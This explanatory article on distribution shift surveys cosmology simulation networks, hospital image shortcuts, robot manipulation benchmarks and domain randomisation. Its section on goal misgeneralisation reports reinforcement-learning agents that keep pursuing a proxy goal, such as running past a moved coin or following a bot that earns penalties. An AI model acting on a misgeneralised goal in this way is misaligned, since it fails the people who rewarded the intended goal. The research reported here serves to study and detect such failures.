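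Angjoo Kanazawa told Scientific American that language models already have a very good world model. But she thinks they still lack something a general intelligence would need, which is the ability to take in a continuous stream of observations and update its understanding as it goes. Astra did this within a game by keeping notes and earlier reasoning, but playing did not change its weights. Without the notes or the saved reasoning, it would have to learn the same game again.

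## Why do systems that pass their tests fail in use?

In fields as different as cosmology, medicine and robotics, systems that relied on peculiarities of their training data have passed their tests and then failed in other settings.

### Learning from simulated universes

Two of the numbers cosmologists want to measure are the matter density Ωₘ, the share of the universe's energy that is matter, and σ₈, which describes how strongly that matter clumps together. A network can't learn to estimate these numbers from real examples, because there is only one universe and nobody knows its exact values. Researchers therefore train networks on simulated universes, where they set the values themselves.

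The simulators differ in how they treat processes too small for them to resolve, such as star formation, supernova explosions and the heating of gas by black holes. Each team approximates these processes in its own way. The choice of approximation affects how many galaxies form and where, so a network may learn features specific to one approximation along with the physics. Researchers can check for this with CAMELS, a collection of thousands of simulations that use several different approximations.

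*The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite* (Nagamine, Oku and colleagues, 2026) adds a new simulator, CROCODILE, to the CAMELS collection and uses it to test an existing graph network. The network was trained on galaxies from the IllustrisTNG simulator to estimate Ωₘ and σ₈, with an uncertainty for each, from the galaxies' positions and line-of-sight velocities. The researchers gave it galaxies from 201 CROCODILE universes without changing its weights. The table shows its typical (root-mean-square) error.

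| | IllustrisTNG test set | All 201 CROCODILE universes | The 155 within the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matter density Ωₘ | 0.035 | 0.132 | 0.053 |
| Clumping σ₈ | 0.093 | 0.124 | 0.107 |

Across all 201 universes, the network did no better than always guessing the average of the true values. The last column leaves out 46 universes, or 23 per cent, that contain more galaxies than any of the 1,024 IllustrisTNG universes. Without them, the error for matter density is only 1.5 times the usual error. Nearly all the worst estimates came from those 46. In several universes with a true matter density between about 0.35 and 0.5, the network's estimate was between 0.07 and 0.12, and in one case it was below zero, which is impossible.

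These estimates are surprisingly low, since universes with more matter usually form more galaxies. A controlled test by Nagamine and colleagues helps to explain them. They changed only how finely the simulator divides gas into stars, which raised the number of galaxies in a simulated universe from 5,100 to 9,200. The network's estimate of Ωₘ fell from 0.34 to 0.31, while its estimate of σ₈ rose from 0.74 to 0.89. It had learned to associate extra galaxies mainly with stronger clumping. The fullest CROCODILE universes have about 80,000 galaxies, more than three times the training maximum, and the same response seems to push their estimates of matter density far too low. The straight line fitted to the falling body failed at 3 seconds in much the same way.

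The network was also overconfident. If its stated uncertainties were right, the squared error divided by the squared uncertainty would average about 1. Even without the three worst universes for each parameter, the average was 30 for Ωₘ and 25 for σ₈, so a typical error was roughly five times the stated uncertainty. For universes whose number of galaxies was within the training range, the averages were 4.6 and 22. An engineer who checked that range would therefore have caught the worst estimates of Ωₘ, but not the overconfidence about σ₈. The danger is greater with real observations, because nobody knows the true values.

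A change of simulator does not always cause failure. In 27 CROCODILE universes with standard settings and about 6,000 galaxies each, the network's estimates had only small biases and its uncertainties were about right. The study tested only one network and one kind of input. Nagamine and colleagues describe earlier work in which a network trained on another simulator, ASTRID, did well on the others, while networks trained on IllustrisTNG or SIMBA did not. The earlier work attributed this mainly to ASTRID's wide range of galaxy numbers, from about 30 to 5,000 per simulated box.

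Another approach is to train on several simulators and discourage the network from learning what distinguishes them. Jo, Genel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robustness Across Cosmological Simulation Models Illustristing, SIMBA, Astrid, and Eagle*, trained a network on maps of hydrogen gas, pushing its internal features to carry as little information as possible about which simulator had produced a map. On simulators left out of training, this improved performance by about 17 per cent for Ωₘ and 38 per cent for σ₈. But they caution that even the full range of CAMELS simulations may not include a universe like ours.

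### When earlier training hides new physics

A network can also rely too heavily on the physical laws assumed in its training simulations. Most simulations follow the standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM, but researchers are also looking for departures from it, such as the effects of neutrinos with mass. Simulating these departures takes a lot of computation. In *Transfer Learning Beyond the Standard Model*, Krishnaraj, Bayer and colleagues (2025) therefore trained networks on up to 22,000 standard simulations, then fine-tuned them on a much smaller number with different physics.

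For massive neutrinos, the pretrained network sometimes needed only about a tenth as many compute-heavy simulations as a network trained from scratch to reach the same total error. Pretraining also helped with a modified law of gravity.

With one kind of input, however, pretraining made the estimates of σ₈ and neutrino mass worse. This is *negative transfer*, in which earlier training harms later learning. It occurred because raising the neutrino mass has a similar effect on how matter clusters to lowering σ₈. Suppose, in made-up units, that the clustering in the data equals s − m, where s is the effect of σ₈ and m is the effect of neutrino mass. In every standard simulation m is zero, so the network learns that clustering equals s. If a new universe has an s of 0.8 and an m of 0.1, the clustering is 0.7, and the network will at first estimate that s is 0.7 and m is zero. Fine-tuning has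 to undo the learned link between clustering and s alone before the network can separate the two effects.

More tests on standard universes would not reveal the problem, because neutrino mass is zero in all of them. Even the average error on the new universes could hide it, because the total error across all the parameters fell while the errors for σ₈ and neutrino mass rose.

The problem appeared when the input was the marked power spectrum, a measure of clustering that weights regions by their density and is very sensitive to both quantities. Pretraining did not cause this confusion with the ordinary power spectrum, which is less sensitive to them. In SciTechDaily's *AI Learned the Rules of the Universe and That Became a Problem* (2026), Krishnaraj says that the effect follows from such overlaps between physical quantities and is not random.

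The network's design also mattered. The best version had spare outputs that did nothing during pretraining and later produced the new quantities. When Krishnaraj and colleagues instead froze the pretrained network and trained only new layers on top of it, negative transfer was severe enough to raise the total error as well. The frozen features fitted standard physics too closely for the new layers to recover what was missing.

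The networks were small and worked only with simulated data, and the researchers gave them the correct neutrino masses as labels during fine-tuning. A search for physics that nobody has thought to simulate would have no such labels.

### Networks that recognise the hospital

Hospitals differ in their scanners, patients and how staff label images, and these differences can leave traces in medical data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration of this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on new images from both places and from Indiana University.

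The AUC measures performance as the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect system has an AUC of 1. The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

Networks could also identify which of the two places an image came from with more than 99.9 per cent accuracy. This helped them predict pneumonia, because about 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images showed it, compared with about 1 per cent of the NIH images. A rule that gave every Mount Sinai image the same score, and every NIH image the same lower score, would have an AUC of about 0.86 without using any information about the lungs. The rule would be useless within a single hospital because every patient would get the same score.

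Zech and colleagues tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates mattered by varying it. When they made pneumonia ten times as common in one source as in the other, the network did better on the ordinary test but not on the data from Indiana.

The same problem returned during the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers rushed to build detectors from the images available. Positive and negative images often came from different collections. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) found that such detectors relied on features unrelated to the disease, including text markers on the images and the patient's position. The detectors appeared accurate on held-out images but did much worse on images from other hospitals.

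A similar gap can appear after a system is in wide use. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software, sold a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis. It raised alerts in 18 per cent of stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis.

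The Epic study is strong evidence that a developer's figures may not hold at another hospital, but weaker evidence of why. Differences in patients, treatment habits or the definition of sepsis could each have contributed. The X-ray experiments identify the mechanism more clearly, because the researchers could show what information the networks used.

These systems are older, but moving models to a new hospital still caused problems in 2025. In the study by Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues described earlier, models that did better on familiar chest X-rays tended to do worse on most of the images from a new hospital system. A hospital that chose the model with the best ordinary test score might therefore get a worse model for most of its patients.

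### Robots that have memorised the test

LIBERO is a popular set of simulated tasks for robot arms, such as putting a bottle in a basket. Researchers use it to test *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The usual version has four groups of ten tasks, with about 50 recorded demonstrations per task for training. Many models now succeed more than 95 per cent of the time.

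Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that the test tasks are almost the same as the training tasks. The instruction, the objects and the surroundings do not change, and the starting positions differ so little that the difference is hard to see. The researchers therefore changed the scenes in ways that a robot that understood its task should handle:

- When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a tin of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup.
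- When they removed the bottle, the robot reached for the place where it usually stood and grasped at the air.
- When they replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of letters, the robot still put the salad dressing in the basket.

The models could also put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on separately, but failed when one instruction asked for both. Zhou and colleagues say in their abstract that performance collapses to 0.0 per cent, but this was not true of every model and test. When they moved the objects, π₀.₅, the strongest of the three models, still succeeded 38 per cent of the time on one group of tasks.

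*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates in per cent for three of them.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π₀ | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera position | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
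| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Arrangement of objects | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT seems to cope well with new wording because its actions depend little on the instruction. On the LIBERO-Object tasks, it did about as well with no instruction. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell almost to zero, because it tended to carry out the original task. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports a similar test in which OpenVLA-OFT completed the scene's usual task in 97 to 100 per cent of attempts and the requested one in at most 1 per cent.

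The models ignored the instruction because they could usually do the training tasks without it. In most of LIBERO, each scene comes with only one task, so the image is enough to identify the task. *LangForce* (2026) tested this with a model that received only images. It succeeded on 99.6 per cent of LIBERO-Object tasks, compared with 98.8 per cent for the full model. In LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene, its success rate was 9.8 per cent, about the same as guessing. The full model reached 97.4 per cent there, so a VLA can learn to use instructions when the image doesn't identify the task.

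### Newer models and a simple rival

Newer models do much better on LIBERO-Plus. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that one of them, ABot-M0, succeeded on 80 per cent of all 10,030 altered tasks without extra training, compared with 97 per cent of the original tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 per cent for its own model, although changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of the scene remained difficult.

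A high score on altered tasks does not necessarily mean that a robot understands them, however. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, tested a method that looks up what to do in the recorded demonstrations. At each moment, the program finds the 13 recorded moments most similar to the current one, each from a different demonstration, and combines the movements that followed them:

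next movements = Σᵢ αᵢaᵢ, with αᵢ proportional to e^(−dᵢ/τ)

Here aᵢ is a recorded sequence of movements, dᵢ is how much the recorded moment differs from the current one, and τ sets how strongly the program favours the closest matches. The program measures similarity using images, the instruction, the arm's position and recent history. Its image and language networks are already trained, so it needs no training on robot movements. The table compares this method with some of the nine VLAs in the study on 420 altered tasks from LIBERO-Plus.

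| Method | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 97.7 | 85.5 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.5 | 82.6 |
| VLA-JEPA | 97.2 | 74.0 |
| X-VLA | 94.5 | 64.5 |
| π₀-FAST | 90.6 | 25.7 |
| Looking up demonstrations | 91.7 | 82.4 |

The lookup method beat seven of the nine VLAs on the altered tasks, and its performance dropped less than any of theirs. This is probably because many of the changes affect what the robot sees more than how it has to move, so a recorded movement still works. The method also needed many recordings. With a tenth of the demonstrations, it completed only 77.4 per cent of the original tasks.

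The result does not prove that VLAs work by looking up demonstrations, since two different methods can succeed on the same test. But Grachev and colleagues also compared the movements directly. Every VLA they could compare this way stayed closer to a training demonstration of the same task than held-out human demonstrations did. They describe this as a sign that the models stay close to what they were shown.

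Some models also seem to learn useful information that they then fail to use. Grachev and colleagues searched for similar moments using the internal representations of π₀-FAST, and this lookup method succeeded on 74.0 per cent of the altered tasks, compared with 25.7 per cent for the complete model. The part that interprets images and text had apparently kept enough information to choose a suitable movement, but the part that produces movements did not use it well.

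### Changes in the middle of a task

LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO change the scene before the robot starts, but in a kitchen, someone may move a cup while the robot is reaching for it. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested 14 models on 8,000 pairs of attempts. Both attempts in a pair began with the same scene and the same movements, and then something changed in one of them. For example, the target moved, the camera shifted or an obstacle appeared. Because the two attempts were identical until then, the researchers could attribute the difference in success to the change.

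The change lowered every model's success rate, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. SmolVLA's fell least, but only because it rarely succeeded before. The change made it fail in 56.1 per cent of the cases it could otherwise complete. Even MolmoAct2, which had the highest success rate after the change, failed in 20.8 per cent of those it could otherwise complete.

Moving the target or its destination usually did the most harm, along with changes to the camera or its image. Changes to lighting or background did less harm. Many of these models plan several movements at a time and carry them out before taking in a new image, so some movements may be out of date. But changing how often the models received new images did not close the gap at any setting tested.

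Several of the models learn both to act and to predict what will happen next, so they contain a kind of world model. They were not consistently better or worse than the others. Two ordinary VLAs had the highest success rates after a change, MolmoAct2 with 66.9 per cent and π₀.₅ with 65.7 per cent. The best model that also learns to predict reached 59.3 per cent. Zhang and colleagues caution that the models also differ in size, training and settings, so the comparison cannot show how much learning to predict helps.

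## Does training in more varied worlds prevent these failures?

In the LIBERO tests, a robot learned to use its instructions when ten tasks shared one scene. More variety in training can help by making shortcuts unreliable, so that a model succeeds only by learning regularities common to all the training worlds. It can also widen the range of conditions covered in training, which makes the real world more likely to fall within that range.

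### How many game levels are enough?

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Researchers usually tested such agents on the same game levels the agents had trained on, so the tests couldn't distinguish skill from memory. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) therefore introduced CoinRun, a game that can generate a practically unlimited number of levels. The agent starts on the left and must get past obstacles to a coin on the far right.

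The researchers trained agents on different numbers of levels for the same total number of steps, then tested them on new levels generated by the same program. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
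| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly every training level but only two thirds of the new ones. Closing this gap took thousands of training levels. In a maze game, the gap was still 12 percentage points with 16,000 training levels and disappeared only at about 128,000.

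*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to Procgen, a collection of 16 games. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In another experiment, agents played the levels in a fixed order and moved on only after completing each one. They became good at the first several levels, but when the researchers shuffled the order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general.

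All the test levels came from the program that made the training levels, so these experiments give little evidence about performance on levels from a different distribution. Cobbe and colleagues mention earlier work in which success on human-designed levels depended strongly on which programs generated the training levels.

### A coin in the wrong place

The video game CoinRun varies the terrain and obstacles between levels but always puts the coin at the end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 of these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. "Get the coin" and "run to the right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the varied levels gave the agents no evidence for choosing between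 them.

Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. An agent misgeneralises its goal if, in a new environment, it keeps its abilities but gets little reward because it acts as though it had a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. An agent that gets stuck or falls into a pit has instead failed to generalise its abilities.

To distinguish the two, the researchers compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

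p_goal(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_rule(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here p_goal is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing a goal R, and p_rule is its probability if the agent is following a fixed rule d for reacting to what is in front of it. The weights η express how plausible each goal or rule is beforehand. If the reward is low and p_goal is larger than p_rule, the agent has misgeneralised its goal. The researchers tried this method on artificial paths in a small grid. The method gave a probability of over 99.9 per cent that paths to the wrong square were goal-directed, and 7 per cent that paths wandering at random from an unfamiliar starting point were. In a complicated game, the sums quickly become too large to compute.

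Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by moving the coin in only 2 per cent of training levels, and moving it in more levels helped further. Such a small share can matter because going to the coin earns the reward in every level, while running to the end fails in levels where the coin has been moved. On Coloured MNIST, by contrast, a network that ignored colour would make more training errors than one that used it. But exceptions in the training data are not always enough. In the research on simplicity bias described earlier, networks kept using a simple feature that was wrong 5 per cent of the time.

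A little variety also helped less in a maze game, where the agent had to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner, the agent did better on mazes with the cheese in random places, but it kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

In another maze, the target during training was a yellow diagonal line in a random position. The researchers then offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and the agent went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. The target's position had varied in training but its colour and shape had not, so whether the agent followed colour or shape depended on its inductive bias.

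Training can also lack variety because its episodes are too short. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained agents to collect apples while monsters chased them. Shields gave protection but no reward. Some agents trained on games of 25 steps, where monsters were nearly always present, so collecting shields was sensible. In games of 200 steps, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when they could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on games of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on games of 200.

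Goal misgeneralisation can do more harm than incompetence. In another of these experiments, an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed the bot and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe the penalties. An agent that moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

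### Randomising a simulator

Robots can practise in a simulator without breaking anything, but no simulator matches reality exactly. *Domain randomisation* randomly varies the simulator's friction, masses, lighting and other properties during training. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces the idea to Jakobi, who suggested in 1997 completely randomising whatever in the simulator has no basis in reality and slightly randomising whatever does.

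In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) hoped that with enough variation, the real world would be "just another variation" to a network. They trained networks to locate an object on a table from a single simulated image. The images had random, unrealistic colours and patterns, random lights and camera positions, and up to ten other objects. On real photographs, the average error was about 1.5 centimetres. A robot using two of the most consistent networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

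Here too, variety helped mainly with whatever the researchers had varied. When they trained without other objects on the table, the error for an object alone barely changed, from 1.3 to 1.5 centimetres, but the error for an object among others rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres.

OpenAI used the same method on a much harder problem in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), training a vision network and a control policy entirely in simulation. Without randomisation, the vision network's estimate of the cube's orientation was off by 4° on simulated images and 129° on real ones. Random guesses would be off by about 127° on average, so the network did no better than chance on real images. With randomisation, the error was 6.5° on simulated images and 7.8° on real ones.

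People had previously set the range of each property by hand. Akkaya and colleagues automated this:

1. Start with a single simulation that matches measurements of the real hand.
2. Choose one property, such as friction, and set it to the edge of its current range.
3. Widen the range if the policy does well there, and narrow it if the policy does badly.
4. Repeat this with other properties throughout training.

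They compared policies on a simpler task, turning a block to a series of target positions. The table gives the average number of consecutive successes, capped at 50.

| Randomisation | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, small | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, extra large | 45.0 | 16.0 |
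| Automatic, largest | 46.7 | 32.0 |

Policies with wider ranges did better on the real hand, but they had also trained for longer. The fairest comparison is between the policy with hand-set ranges and the one with large automatic ranges, since they trained for the same time. The figures for the real hand are rough because they average only ten attempts.

With the cube, the best policy completed a sequence of 15 face rotations in 60 per cent of attempts and a sequence of 26 in 20 per cent. A separate program worked out the moves, and sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the success rates were 20 per cent for the shorter sequence and 0 per cent for the longer one.

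The policy had a memory, so it could do more than rely on what all the simulated worlds had in common. It had apparently learned to identify which kind of world it was in. In simulation, it took about 5.6 seconds to turn the cube over the first time and about 4 seconds on later turns. When the researchers changed the physics during an attempt, the times rose and then fell again.

### Current practice in robotics

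Domain randomisation is now standard for humanoid robots, according to *FADA* (2026), a paper on adapting such robots to real hardware. In *AdaptManip* (2026), a humanoid learned to lift and carry boxes in a simulator that varied their mass, size and friction. After a check in simulation, the policy worked on the real robot without further tuning. *Imagine2Real* (2026) varies object mass from 0.05 to 1.5 kilograms and pushes the simulated robot every few seconds.

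More variation is not always better, because a policy that has to work in every simulated world may not perform especially well in any of them. *FADA* notes that broad ranges of variation often make robots too cautious. *ZEST* (2026), which trains robots in athletic movements, randomises its simulations sparingly because too much variation can make the robots either too cautious or too aggressive.

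Engineers also have to vary the right things. In *HuMBLE* (2026), the training already varied properties such as the masses of a robot's parts, yet a humanoid's ankles were too stiff when the researchers first ran the final policy on the real machine. They dealt with this by adding random bumps to the simulated ground, a change they didn't know they needed until they had tested the real robot.

Theory is of limited help in choosing the ranges. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026) points out that the known limits on how much performance a randomised policy can lose in reality assume a finite number of actions. Most robots can vary their movements continuously.

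The method has also spread beyond robotics. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies it to AI agents that use software tools, training them with garbled text, temporary tool failures and irrelevant tools to choose from.

### Training inside generated worlds

Somebody has to program the worlds in a conventional simulator, which limits their variety. A generative model could supply many more worlds. Google's Project Genie, released in January 2026, turns a picture or a short description into a world that a user can explore. According to Mint, Google thinks that household robots that shop for ingredients, or self-driving cars on country roads, would be impossible without world models. A robot shopkeeper might need billions of hours of experience, which would be much easier to generate than to record.

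Project Genie's worlds stay consistent for at most 60 seconds. In a generated supermarket, the contents of the next aisle do not exist until the user walks into it. Video also leaves out things that matter, such as the smell from a broken freezer. Dreamer 4, described earlier, is better evidence than Project Genie that practice in a generated world can work, at least within one game.

Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* raises the more basic objection that an error in a generated world can spread to every system trained in it, every certificate based on tests in it and every decision that relies on it.

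Suppose wet roads in a generated world look right, but cars brake on them as if they were dry. At 72 kilometres an hour, a car needs about 29 metres to stop on a dry road (friction coefficient 0.7) and about 51 metres on a wet one (0.4). A driving system trained in this world would learn to brake too late on wet roads. Test drives in the same world would not reveal the mistake, and if several companies used it, all their cars would have the same fault. In a conventional simulator, an engineer who was unsure about the friction could vary it. This may be harder in a world generated from video, which may not have a separate setting for friction.

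Stanford Law School proposes that anyone deploying a system should first show, with real-world evidence, that the learned environment is valid for the intended use. For the driving system, that would mean measuring braking distances on real wet roads.

### What developers can check beforehand

Developers can hold back a whole source of training worlds for testing, as researchers do in domain generalisation. The block-turning results illustrate the benefit. The policy trained with hand-set ranges scored 42.5 in simulation, but the simulated test varied the physics in much the same way as its training, so the score measured performance on familiar worlds. The automatically randomised policies had never trained on the test's distribution, and they ranked in the same order in simulation as on the real hand. This is modest evidence, because there were only five policies and three of them were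 stages of a single training run. The test also predicted absolute performance poorly, since a policy that scored 34.4 in simulation scored 3.2 in reality.

A held-out source can also share the flaws of the sources used for training. Tobin and colleagues list gear play and wear among the physical effects that simulators of the time left out, so testing in a second simulator might not have exposed a failure caused by either. They also point out that testing on held-out simulated images cannot measure overfitting to the simulator. Their networks' errors on those images were 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres, at most about a third of the error on real photographs.

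Stress tests separate things that always occurred together in training, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin and the end of the level. Their results need a baseline because an agent can succeed by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, a conventionally trained agent got the moved coin in 59 per cent of levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may simply have been better at staying alive, since it did not seek out the coin and ran past it.

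A stress test covers only the changes its designers think of, and they have to measure the results. Akkaya and colleagues tested their robot hand with a rubber glove on, with some of its fingers tied together, or with a blanket over it. The hand could still turn the cube several times in each case, but the researchers did not measure how much worse it did.

Developers can also add software that warns when an input is unlike the training data. In the cosmology example, a check on the number of galaxies would have caught only some of the errors. Unfamiliar combinations of familiar objects, such as a CoinRun level with the coin in the middle, are harder to detect. The agent's own estimates of future reward would not have given a warning either. Langosco and colleagues found that these estimates were high at the end of a level whether or not the coin was there.

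A warning is useful only if the system can respond safely. Stanford Law School therefore recommends that developers also test how a system behaves at the limits of its learned environment. A robot arm can usually stop and wait for help, but a car on a motorway needs a safe way out of traffic before it can stop.
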